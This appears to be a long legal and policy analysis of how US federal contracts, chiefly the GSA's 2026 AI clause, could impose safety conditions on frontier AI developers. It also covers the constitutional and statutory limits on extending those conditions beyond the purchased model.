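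### What the final clause requires

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets the GSA depart from its normal regulations across a group of contracts. The clause goes into new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists 6 November as the planned date for the update that adds the clause to the schedule.

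The clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which a large language model is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A chatbot for a benefits office would normally qualify. The clause is automatically deleted from the contract when the model is incidental to the product or when the contractor uses it only on internal systems that the government neither buys nor accesses. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the clause as covering the delivery of AI models and not the use of AI. A developer could therefore give an untested model to its own engineers without breaching the clause, provided the model was never used on a government order.

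Most of the remaining duties concern data. The contractor must keep it in agreed locations, let the agency move it to a competitor, and delete it when the contract ends, including any weights fine-tuned for the government. The contractor must also give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model. According to MeriTalk, it must disclose whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet foreign rules.

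The seven-day notice is the provision closest to a safety obligation on the developer. Will reports that a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a change that materially decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same deadline covers changes that materially increase bias or make the model less truthful. If an agency uses the same model as the public, the notice could alert the government to a change that also affects the public. But the provision does not require the contractor to keep the guardrails. The March draft counted the seven days from when the contractor identified the change, and if the final clause works the same way, the changed model could be in use before the agency hears about it. Replacing a model requires a month's warning, so the GSA could have asked for advance notice here too.

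The government can also run automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". "Safety" is broad enough to include tests for dangerous capabilities, but the right to test covers a model that the government is buying, so an agency would normally test it after its public release. The clause also lets the government suspend its use of the model at any time, which doesn't affect other customers' access. If an agency terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. On a $1 million order, the cap is $250,000, a quarter of the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

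A third provision requires commercially reasonable means for human oversight and intervention. For a system that acts in several steps, the contractor must supply a summary of the recorded steps. This could help an official catch an agent doing something dangerous in a government office, but not when the same agent is used elsewhere.

Only one sentence in the clause deals with how the developer builds its model in general. It requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. This sentence replaced the June draft's longer rules on ideology, a change that relieved several commenters interviewed in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). If the GSA can ask for reasonable efforts to train an accurate model, it could presumably ask for the same efforts to train one that refuses to help build a weapon, but it has not done so.

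| Term | Main aim | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon "any lawful use" language | Removes the developer's limits | Allow every lawful use |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | Accuracy and political neutrality | Follow two principles and supply existing documents |
| Defence act, section 1513 | Developer safety | Meet security standards, once they are in contracts |
| GSA rules on storage, training and deletion | Protects government data | Keep data separate and do not reuse it |
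| GSA 72-hour incident report | Protects government data | Report incidents that may affect the data |
| GSA seven-day notice | Developer safety, in part | Report materially weaker guardrails |
| GSA testing right | Mixed | Let the government test the model it buys |

### How the buying route decides who signs

The same model can reach an agency through several kinds of contract, and the route determines which company has to comply.

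Agencies most often buy AI under FAR Part 12, which is meant for products already on the open market. Part 12 limits the government's power to add requirements that are not customary in that market, so negotiations start from the vendor's standard terms. Developers already test their leading models and publish the results, so an agency could argue that asking for those tests is customary. It would have a harder time arguing this for a clause that let it delay a public release. Many agencies add Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini to an existing software licence instead of buying AI separately, and Tillipman explains that changing the AI terms then means renegotiating the whole licence.

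The GSA schedule suits a standard safety condition better. Agencies that order from it inherit the GSA's terms, so one negotiation can cover hundreds of orders. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that the GSA added all three companies' products to the schedule in August 2025. But an ordering agency has little authority to change the master terms, even to improve them. The new clause also fits poorly with Part 12, because it overrides any of the vendor's commercial terms that conflict with it.

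Under FAR Part 15, an agency can negotiate detailed terms on data, transparency and use. This would be the natural place for a demanding safety condition, but the process is slow and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

The Pentagon's four 2025 awards used other transaction agreements. Such an agreement could include an agency's condition covering all of a developer's training, as well as the developer's limits on the agency. The GSA wrote its clause for its own procurements, so the clause does not automatically apply to the Pentagon agreements. They may therefore have no seven-day notice requirement unless the parties negotiated one.

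An agency can also get a model through a cloud company or an integrator, which combines other companies' software into a larger system. The agency then contracts with that intermediary, and the developer's duties come from a private agreement that the agency may never see. A developer can have thousands of government users this way without signing anything with the government. FedScoop describes developers selling through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for FedRAMP accreditation, the federal security approval for cloud services. Claude also reached classified networks through Palantir.

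### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

Tillipman argues that agencies and companies are now settling questions in contracts that Congress should settle by law. Unlike a statute, which applies to everyone in its scope and goes through public debate, a contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can amend it in private. The public learned about changes to the surveillance terms of OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon from a memo that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X.

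She also doubts that contracts offer much protection when something goes wrong. Under an ordinary FAR contract, a supplier that disputes how the government is using its product usually has to keep working and seek money later. Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which governs those claims, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able to terminate, but by then the use it objected to has happened.

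Her examples mostly concern companies trying to restrain the government. With a safety condition, the government is restraining the company, and it has stronger remedies than its suppliers do. It can withhold payment, suspend a model or end a contract for its own convenience. Her worries about enforcement therefore apply less here, but they still apply in part because most agencies lack the technical staff to judge whether a developer has complied, as she notes in her article on the GSA draft.

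Her point about signatories applies whichever side imposes the condition. A standard clause weakens it somewhat by binding every seller to the same terms, and the GSA did hold two rounds of public comment. But the GSA could rescind the deviation without asking Congress, and the deviation would never have bound a developer that stayed off the schedule.

### Flow-down in practice

Flow-down is the usual way to bind companies that did not sign the main contract. It works well when the main contractor is a large manufacturer and its suppliers make parts. In AI, the contractor is often smaller than its supplier. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells the Department of Veterans Affairs a document tool that runs on a large developer's model. The company's only agreement with the developer is a click-through contract it cannot negotiate. Under the March draft, the company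 would have been responsible for the developer's compliance.

Tillipman calls this a "David and Goliath problem". If the developer broke the clause, the government could pursue the small company under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that allows triple damages. The company might have no way to know whether the developer had complied.

The final clause is less severe. The main contractor must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors and can rely on their attestations and existing security certificates. It must pass the clause on to a subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys or operates the model, but only to the extent that the subcontractor handles government data. Legal 500 warns that a contractor may still be responsible for a model it doesn't control.

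The data test determines which developers the clause reaches. If the document tool sends a veteran's file to the developer's servers, the developer is handling government data and the flow-down applies. The flow-down probably doesn't apply if a cloud company runs the same model, with the same dangers, on its own machines and the developer never sees the file.

Nvidia's external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, argued for this approach over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". He was right about data clauses, because a company that never receives a file cannot leak it. But the rule would work poorly for a safety condition, because the company that trained the model made the decisions that matter, whether or not it ever sees a government file.

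Industry objected to the June draft's flow-down requirements for open-weight developers, and PSC, a contractors' association, called them unworkable (PSC, 2026). A developer that has published its model may not know who is using it. Under the final clause, contractors do not have to pass on requirements about foreign origin or control for "fully open" models, whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all published. Models with only published weights are not exempt. These include most well-known open models, such as Meta's Llama and the leading Chinese ones, whose developers keep the training data private.

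Even without an exemption, the terms don't bind Chinese developers whose models contractors download. A contractor that runs one of these models has to justify the choice to the agency, but the developer can train its next model as planned.

### Subsidiaries and government-only models

A developer can also narrow a condition by having a subsidiary sign the contract. OpenAI's 2025 defence award went to OpenAI Public Sector LLC. The GSA's March draft defined the contractor as the entity that enters into the direct contract, so a safety clause with that definition would bind the subsidiary. If the parent company trains the models, the subsidiary's promise to test "its" models might cover very little.

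Companies often set up a separate government business for ordinary reasons, such as security clearances and federal accounting rules, so having one does not suggest that a developer is avoiding anything. The clause can also bind the parent company, which probably counts as a subcontractor under the GSA's definition if it runs the model on its own servers and receives government data. But the parent's duties would still relate only to that contract's data.

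A condition can also end up applying only to a model built for the government. If an agency requires a model to refuse detailed questions about pathogens, the developer can add the refusal to the government version and leave the public version unchanged, even though the public version is the one a terrorist could use. The GSA clause encourages this through its rule on keeping government data separate. It also restricts how contractors may distribute custom versions made for the government, so a developer might need permission to give other customers a safety improvement made specifically for an agency.

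Separate versions of a model are expensive to maintain, so a developer may sell everyone the same one until a condition becomes costly enough to justify a second version.

### Two precedents for wider conditions

Federal contracts have sometimes regulated what a company does outside its government work. Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019 bars agencies from buying telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Since August 2020, it has also barred agencies from contracting with any entity that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to federal work. A furniture company that sells chairs to the Army can become ineligible for federal contracts because its own warehouse network relies on this equipment.

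Applied to AI, the same approach could bar agencies from contracting with a company that releases any frontier model without testing it. But section 889's ban on use applies only to the entity that signs the contract. The regulators who wrote the 2020 rule considered extending the ban to domestic affiliates, but the version they put into force did not. A parent company could therefore keep its Huawei equipment if a subsidiary that used no banned equipment held the contract. Contractors also don't have to pass the ban on use down to their subcontractors.

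Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, covered more of a contractor's business. Contractors promised not to discriminate against any employee or job applicant, including people who never worked on a government order. Larger contractors also had to write affirmative-action plans for their sites. Sites were covered by default, but a company could seek an exemption for a facility entirely separate from its federal work. In some cases the Labor Department also treated closely linked companies as a single contractor.

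President Trump revoked Johnson's order in January 2025 but continued to regulate how contractors treat their staff. According to GSA, Executive Order 14398 of March 2026 establishes that agencies should not do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory diversity activities. Presidents of both parties have therefore used contracts to influence conduct well beyond the product being sold. The default in Johnson's order is the more useful lesson for AI, because a clause could likewise cover all of a contractor's frontier models and make the company apply for any exception. How far the law would allow this is a separate question.

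### One testing clause at three scopes

Suppose an agency writes a clause requiring tests for dangerous capabilities. Under the clause, before a company first gives anyone outside it access to a frontier model, it must check whether the model can give serious help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks and send the government the results.

A hypothetical developer, Northgate, produces five models in a year. It releases three to the public and keeps one for its own researchers. The fifth is a government version of one of the public models. Northgate sells it through a subsidiary, Northgate Federal, which adapts the model for agencies and develops nothing else.

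The clause could cover only the delivered model, every model that the contracting entity develops, or every model developed anywhere in the corporate group. The table shows how many of Northgate's five models it would cover in each case. In the second column, the parent both signs the contract and adapts the model. In the third, a cloud company signs and resells one of Northgate's public models.

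| Scope of the clause | Northgate Federal signs | Northgate signs | Cloud company signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contracting entity | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Whole corporate group | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Under the narrowest scope, Northgate tests the government version when the public is already using the underlying model, so the test comes too late to influence the public release. The test is still worth doing because adapting a model can weaken its refusals. When a cloud company resells a public model, it can pass on only the results of tests that Northgate has already run, and Northgate may not have run any.

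If the clause applies only to the contracting entity, it covers one model or four, depending on which company signs. Northgate chooses which company signs, so this scope is the easiest to avoid. A developer with no subsidiary would face a much heavier obligation than Northgate under the same wording.

Covering the corporate group removes the advantage of using a subsidiary, but it is also the scope most likely to make a developer leave. The drafter would need to define the group by control, as section 889's regulators would have had to do for affiliates. xAI is part of SpaceX, so a signature by SpaceX would cover Grok. Nvidia backs Reflection AI, but a signature by Nvidia would cover Reflection's models only if Nvidia controlled the company.

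No version of the clause covers the fifth model, which Northgate keeps for its researchers, because the duty begins when a model becomes available outside the company. If the duty began with internal use, the group-wide figure would rise from four to five.

To change the zeros in the last column, the agency could instead buy only models whose developer tests everything it releases. The cloud company would then need a signed statement from Northgate before it could sell the agency the model, and the condition would cover all four released models even though Northgate had no federal contract. Northgate could still refuse to sign, in which case the cloud company would have to offer the agency another developer's model.

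## How far the law lets a condition extend beyond the purchase

The First Amendment limits the conditions the government can place on a contractor's speech, and the Procurement Act limits the conditions a president can impose without new legislation. A clause that covers only the model an agency buys is unlikely to exceed either limit, but one that covers every model the developer trains could exceed both.

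### What the speech cases allow

The government can decide what its money pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), clinics with federal family-planning grants challenged rules that barred their funded projects from advocating abortion. The Supreme Court upheld the rules. Congress had chosen to pay for some kinds of family planning and not others, and the clinics could still advocate abortion through separate projects that used other money.

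A company that dislikes a condition can usually turn down the money. The Supreme Court majority in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) called this the general rule, citing an earlier case in which public libraries had to install filtering software to get federal money for internet access. A library could still offer unfiltered access at its own expense.

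The 2013 case is also the main authority for the exception. Congress had authorised billions of dollars for groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that each group adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with prostitutes and feared that the policy would make this harder and force them to censor their privately funded discussions. The Supreme Court struck the condition down by six votes to two. Another condition, which nobody challenged, already stopped the groups from spending federal money on promoting prostitution, so the policy requirement went further and controlled what they said on their own time and with their own money.

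The Court distinguished conditions that define a spending programme from conditions that use the funding to regulate speech outside it. It admitted the line is "hardly clear", because an agency can always describe its programme broadly enough to include the condition. One sign is whether the recipient has another way to speak. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Court let Congress deny a tax exemption to charities that lobbied heavily, because a charity could still lobby through a separate affiliate. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), it struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal money, because even a station that got 1% of its budget from the government could not editorialise at all.

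Justice Scalia, dissenting in the 2013 case with Justice Thomas, thought the government does not coerce a group by making an offer it can refuse. He would have allowed any ideological condition that was relevant to the programme, partly because a grant for AIDS work frees a group's own money for other purposes. The point about freeing money is somewhat persuasive for AI, since income from a federal contract helps support a company that is also training its next model. But the majority wanted evidence that federal money would replace private money, and the government had none.

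*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) held that the First Amendment protects existing government contractors from losing work in retaliation for speech on public matters, though judges must weigh that speech against the government's interests as a buyer. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a bidder with no existing relationship gets the same protection. An agency may therefore have more freedom in choosing a developer than in dropping one after a public argument, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

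Courts treat conditions on conduct more leniently. *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (*FAIR*, 2006) began when law schools restricted military recruiters in protest at the armed forces' exclusion of openly gay people. Congress had threatened to withdraw federal funds from an entire university if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the condition, reasoning that Congress could have ordered equal access directly and so could also make it a condition of funding. The schools had to send emails and post notices for the recruiters, but the Court treated this speech as incidental to the conduct being regulated, and the schools remained free to criticise the military.

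*FAIR* is the most helpful of these cases for anyone drafting a broad AI condition, because the penalty applied to the whole university, including departments uninvolved in the dispute.

### Four AI obligations

A court would ask whether an obligation governs speech and, if so, whether the developer can still speak freely outside the purchase.

The easiest obligation to defend is testing the model that the agency buys. The test is a product specification, like an order for trucks that have passed a crash test. Under *Rust*, the government can also decide what kind of answers it wants from a model it pays for. The developer's best reply is that it sells the same model to everyone, so a test that leads it to add refusals also changes what the public can read. But the developer could build a separate version for the government, much as the charities in *Regan* could set up an affiliate. A second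 version might be expensive, and that would help the developer somewhat because the Court in *Regan* noted that keeping an affiliate was not unduly burdensome.

Securing weights looks like conduct rather than speech, because encrypting a file and controlling who can open it express no opinion. *FAIR* therefore suggests that the government could require it even for models it doesn't buy. But if a clause required every frontier model's weights to stay secret, open-weight developers could no longer publish theirs and would have a much stronger speech claim. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering how developers protect *unreleased* weights, and a federal clause could do the same.

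An obligation to publish a safety framework for all models would be much harder to defend, because the company would have to speak publicly about products the government has not bought. A framework also involves disputed judgments about which dangers are catastrophic and how much risk is acceptable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that requiring a safety framework is similar.

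The government's best answer is that the AIDS groups had to profess a belief, while a developer only has to describe what it does. A developer that does very little could comply by saying so. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have also been more tolerant of rules that make companies disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell. This is a good argument for requiring a developer to publish test results, but a weaker one for requiring it to publish its views on acceptable risk. An agency could avoid much of the problem by asking to see the framework in confidence as part of checking its supplier.

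The fourth obligation, withholding an unrelated model from release, is the riskiest. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. An open-weight developer would argue that it protects model weights for the same reason. If a court agreed, the condition would resemble the ban on editorials, because a small federal contract would stop the company from publishing something unrelated to the contract.

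The government would reply that weights are mainly a tool, since people run them and almost nobody reads them. Its position would be stronger against a company that only sells access to a model on its own servers and never publishes the weights. Tying the restriction to a failed test for dangerous capabilities would also help, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that let officials decide case by case what people may publish.

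### The link to economy and efficiency

A condition that governs only conduct can still fail if the president had no power to impose it. Presidents usually base government-wide conditions for contractors on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. The Act lets the president set policies to carry out its purposes, which include an "economical and efficient" system of purchasing. Courts require a link between the condition and that aim, but they disagree about how close the link must be.

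The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has accepted the loosest link between a condition and the purchase. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), it upheld President Carter's order that large contractors follow his wage and price guidelines. The court thought the link was close enough because slower inflation would eventually make the government's purchases cheaper. In 2003 it upheld an order that contractors put up posters about workers' rights over union dues, though it conceded that the link might seem attenuated.

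Other courts were stricter about President Biden's 2021 order on COVID-19 vaccination. The mandate covered contractors' employees who worked on federal contracts and many others who worked at the same sites. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish with fewer delays. In *Georgia v. President* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit found that Biden had probably exceeded his power. Congress had passed specific laws to set particular conditions on contractors, and none of them let agencies base all their purchasing on the health of a supplier's workforce. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023). It read the Act as a power to make the government's own purchasing more efficient, but not to make contractors' employees more efficient.

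A Ninth Circuit panel disagreed three months later in *Mayes v. Biden*, finding that fewer absences and delays were enough to justify the order. Biden revoked the order in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit vacated the panel's decision that December because the dispute was moot. The decision is no longer precedent, but government lawyers can still use its reasoning.

Appeals courts also split over Biden's order raising the minimum wage on federal contracts to $15 an hour. The Tenth Circuit in 2024 and the Fifth Circuit in 2025 sided with the government, while a Ninth Circuit panel in 2024 found that the order went beyond the Act. President Trump revoked the order in March 2025, before the Supreme Court had resolved the split.

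An AI condition on the purchased model should satisfy any of these courts, since a model that fails or leaks data costs the agency money. To cover the developer's other models, the government would need an argument more like the one for vaccination. It could argue that a developer that loses control of one model may be unable to keep supplying another, or that thieves could study a stolen model to find weaknesses in a related one that agencies use. The D.C. Circuit might accept either argument, but the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits probably would not. Withholding an unrelated model seems unlikely to save an agency money.

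| Obligation | What it resembles | Speech objection | Link to economy and efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model sold | Product specification | Weak | Strong |
| Secure unreleased weights of all models | Conduct | Weak | Strong for the model sold, disputed for the rest |
| Publish a safety framework for all models | Leverage over speech | Strong, but weaker for test results | Disputed |
| Withhold an unrelated model | Leverage over speech if the developer would publish the weights, otherwise closer to conduct | Strong for published weights, weaker for hosted access | Very weak |

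Agencies face a similar limit when they write their own specifications. Federal competition law allows restrictive requirements only where the agency needs them or another law authorises them, and a would-be bidder can file a protest.

### Could Congress cover the whole company?

The Procurement Act limits the conditions presidents can set, but Congress can set broader ones by passing another statute. In 1988, Congress extended a funding condition from a single programme to a whole institution.

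Grove City College in Pennsylvania refused direct federal aid, but some of its students paid their fees with federal grants. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the grants brought the college under Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in federally funded education. But Title IX applied to a "program or activity" that received federal money, and the Court read this to mean only the college's financial aid programme. The Court also briefly rejected the college's First Amendment objection, reasoning that the college could avoid the condition by leaving the grant programme, as it later did.

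Congress responded by passing the Civil Rights Restoration Act over President Reagan's veto in March 1988. The Act redefined "program or activity" to mean all the operations of a college if any part of it receives federal aid. It made the same change to the funding laws on race, disability and age.

Congress could probably do the same for AI developers if the duty is to test models or secure weights. It could require both directly under its power over interstate commerce, so by the reasoning in *FAIR* it could also make them conditions of selling to the government. Section 889, the ban on Huawei equipment, already governs what contractors use outside their federal work. A statute would help less with a duty to publish a framework or withhold a model. The Court struck down the pledge in the AIDS case even though a statute required it.

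The 1988 Act would need changes before it could serve as a model. It covers grants and other assistance, but not ordinary government purchases. It is also more lenient towards businesses than colleges. The Act covers an entire company only if the aid goes to the company as a whole or the company mainly provides a service such as education, health care or housing. Otherwise it covers only the plant or separate site that receives the aid. A developer that took federal aid for one data centre might therefore owe duties only there, so Congress would have to write a broader definition for AI.

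Bateyko and Levy (2025) point out in *One Bad NOFO?* that agencies can rarely add rules to a grant after funding begins. A new condition would therefore mostly affect later awards. If Congress had enough votes to bind all of a contractor's models, it might also have enough to bind every developer directly. A condition on contractors would then be useful mainly as a compromise.

### The diversity certifications

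The most recent test of conditions that extend beyond funded work concerns diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to include two new terms in every contract and grant. Recipients must certify that none of their DEI programmes, whoever funds them, violates federal anti-discrimination law. They must also agree that their compliance with that law is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier for the government to sue them under the False Claims Act.

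A district court blocked the certification, but the Fourth Circuit lifted the injunction on 6 February 2026. In the opinion, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), the judges wrote that the words "any programs" gave them "some pause, but not enough". They reasoned that the certification only requires recipients to obey existing law, and that nobody has a First Amendment right to run a programme that breaks it. The plaintiffs had challenged the certification on its face, so they had to show that a substantial number of its applications would be unconstitutional. A recipient can still sue if an agency treats its lawful programme as illegal.

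The ruling suggests that a company-wide AI clause could require a developer to certify that all of its models comply with existing safety law. This would add the threat of triple damages to the developer's existing duties. But the clause would create no new duties, and there is no federal law on frontier models for it to enforce.

A second order, in March 2026, applied only to contractors and led to a standard clause, FAR 52.222-90. On 14 October Adam Abelson, a federal judge in Maryland, refused to block the order (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that he read the clause as banning only intentional discrimination based on race or ethnicity, which is already illegal, and as covering only work under the contract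 that contains it. Abelson added that enforcement over speech or conduct outside the contract "may well be unconstitutional retaliation". His remark bears directly on company-wide AI conditions, but other courts don't have to follow it because it comes from one district judge at a preliminary stage.

The plaintiffs lost the motion but were fairly pleased with the reasoning. Their lawyers at Democracy Forward, an advocacy group, said the ruling "defangs" the order, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Judge declines to block Trump’s March anti-DEI order for federal contractors*. On 28 October the plaintiffs dropped the case without prejudice, so they could sue again, citing the narrow reading and several government concessions. National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398* (2026) notes that the clause remains in force.

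As of 25 November, the administration's use of contracts to enforce employment policies had avoided further judicial scrutiny "for the moment", according to *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026). Companies still have reason to be careful, because a related Justice Department initiative has already produced at least two False Claims Act settlements, according to Arnold & Porter's *DEI-Fined* (2026).

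The next ruling may be about agencies' statutory authority rather than speech. In *Maryland v. Hegseth*, nineteen states and the District of Columbia argue that agencies exceeded that authority when they carried out the March order. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the order falls within settled law, according to Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*. The suit was still pending in October.

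Grant recipients have done better in court than contractors. In *County of King v. Turner* (2026), decided on 25 August, a divided Ninth Circuit panel largely upheld an injunction against conditions on housing and transport grants. According to PublicCEO's *Santa Clara County and Broad Coalition Win Major Ninth Circuit Decision* (2026), which gives the winning side's account, the court ruled that agencies cannot impose DEI conditions on everything a recipient does, including programmes with no federal funding. The court narrowed the injunction only for conditions requiring federally funded programmes to comply with Title VI, the civil rights law on race.

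The panel also objected to making recipients agree in advance that any violation would be material. Judges have to decide materiality from the facts of each case, and the National Law Review article argues the same reasoning applies to the contractor clause. An AI clause under which every missed test counted as material would probably have the same weakness.

Lower courts have blocked other grant conditions. In July a federal judge stopped several agencies from imposing anti-DEI conditions on 11 cities and counties, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Judge blocks Trump anti-DEI conditions on California, Oregon grants* (2026). Snell & Wilmer's *District of Oregon Blocks DHS from Imposing Bans on “Promoting DEI”* (2026) describes a similar order covering disaster relief grants.

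The Fourth and Ninth Circuits do not directly contradict each other. On the certification, the Fourth Circuit considered a free-speech claim against a promise to obey existing law. The cities and counties in the Ninth Circuit case argued that the agencies had exceeded their powers, and the City of San Francisco's *Ninth Circuit protects billions in federal funding to cities and counties* does not list free speech among their claims. Neither court has approved a condition that makes a contractor change lawful behaviour outside its federal work, as most company-wide AI safety conditions would.

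### Legal safety against scope

A narrower condition is easier to defend in court but covers less of the developer's risky activity. For Northgate, the hypothetical developer with five models, a testing clause limited to the delivered model is very likely to survive a challenge, but it covers only that model. A clause for the whole corporate group covers four models, but to defend it without a new statute, the government would need a court to accept a loose link to economy and efficiency.

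A wider clause also loses much of the legal advantage that makes procurement attractive. If the clause requires Northgate to publish a framework for models that no agency uses, Northgate can make much the same First Amendment argument that it could make against a law. The contract still helps the government in practice, because a supplier may not want to sue a large customer.

One compromise is a clause that covers both the delivered model and the public model from which Northgate made it. The agency could argue that it needs test results for both because dangerous capabilities in the original carry over to the delivered model. This would raise coverage to two models out of five. If Northgate signed before releasing the original, the clause could also require testing before the public got access. Because it would affect the public release, the clause would be more open to challenge than one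 covering only the delivered model, but it would be much more clearly linked to the purchase than a group-wide clause.

An agency could also give bidders credit for testing all their frontier models without making it an obligation. The Supreme Court objected to the AIDS pledge partly because it was a continuing condition that went beyond selecting recipients, and *Umbehr* did not settle what rights new bidders have. Scoring bids this way would therefore be legally safer than a company-wide clause, though the agency would still have to show that the score was relevant to its needs. But Northgate could win the contract and then stop testing the models the agency had not bought.

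## Developers with no federal agreement

Even a clause that covers every model in a contractor's corporate group does not apply to a company that never becomes a contractor. Of the 17 developers compared earlier, eight have no known federal agreement: two American start-ups, five Chinese companies and Mistral of France. A ninth, Meta, has an agreement that covers only models agencies could run without it.

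### Commercial laboratories

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has frontier ambitions and no known government business. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 to build safe AI that is more capable than people. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) put the company's value at about $32 billion in July and noted that it had no product and had given no public demonstration in two years. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* cites a Wall Street Journal report that SSI said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence. That plan may have changed, because Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that a product might be close. Globes put the total SSI has raised at $7 billion.

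A procurement condition cannot reach SSI, because agencies have no order to write a clause into and no payment to withhold. California's SB 53 may not do much better, because of its revenue test. Yet SSI could be training a powerful model. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, and that SSI says the money will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

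Nvidia has probably seen more of SSI's work than any agency has. According to Exame, Nvidia agreed to the deal only after getting "rare access" to research that SSI keeps secret. An investor can insist on an inspection before investing, and SSI wanted Nvidia's money and chips. SSI has shown no similar interest in government customers.

Former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company's *Inkling* (2026) describes Tinker, a platform on which customers adapt models to their needs, and announces its first open-weight model, which has 975 billion parameters. The company raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports later talks to raise at least $1 billion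 more at a valuation of at least $40 billion.

Neither start-up yet belongs on a list of frontier developers ranked by capability. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines launched in November 2026, scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, below the 44-point cut-off used earlier. SSI has no score because it has released nothing to test. A weakness of any count based on public benchmarks is that it would give zero weight to a laboratory that kept a dangerous model for its own research.

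Federal conditions could reach either company if it sold to the government. They reached Reflection AI, another young company with large private investments, in May 2026, when the Pentagon put it on the list for classified networks reported by Breaking Defense. But a start-up usually looks for government customers once it has a product, so a condition would normally apply after the company had finished its first frontier model.

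Until then, the only indirect route is through the start-up's suppliers. SSI has trained its systems on Google's chips and will now also use Nvidia's, and both companies have Pentagon agreements. An agency could in theory require them to rent large clusters only to developers that test their models. None of the federal terms described so far does this, and such a requirement would have only a remote link to what the agency buys. A president relying on the Procurement Act would have to explain, for example, how checking Google's cloud customers makes Gemini cheaper for agencies.

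### Foreign developers and supplier bans

Federal rules treat the Chinese laboratories mainly as suppliers to keep out. The defence act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* also covers AI from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20%. Legis1 reports that another section of the act directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek too.

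The ban on contractors' use of these models is narrower than section 889's ban on Huawei equipment. It applies only to work on defence contracts, so a missile manufacturer could still use DeepSeek to write its advertising. The Secretary of Defense can also waive the DeepSeek ban case by case, for purposes such as research, security testing or mission-critical work.

Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi are outside the mandatory part of section 1532, unless one of them has the necessary link to High Flyer. For other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the act told the Secretary only to consider guidance excluding their AI. If he issues guidance, contractors must also stop using the AI it covers in their defence work. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense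 Authorization Act* overstate the prohibition by describing it as if it already covered those countries' AI in general.

These measures protect agencies from leaked data and from models that a foreign government might have influenced. But they should not count as reach, because they don't require DeepSeek to test a model, secure its weights or report an incident. They also make a future safety condition harder to impose, because the Pentagon can't threaten to end a contract with a developer that is barred from selling to it. Excluding DeepSeek may well be right on security grounds, and the government probably had little bargaining power over the company anyway.

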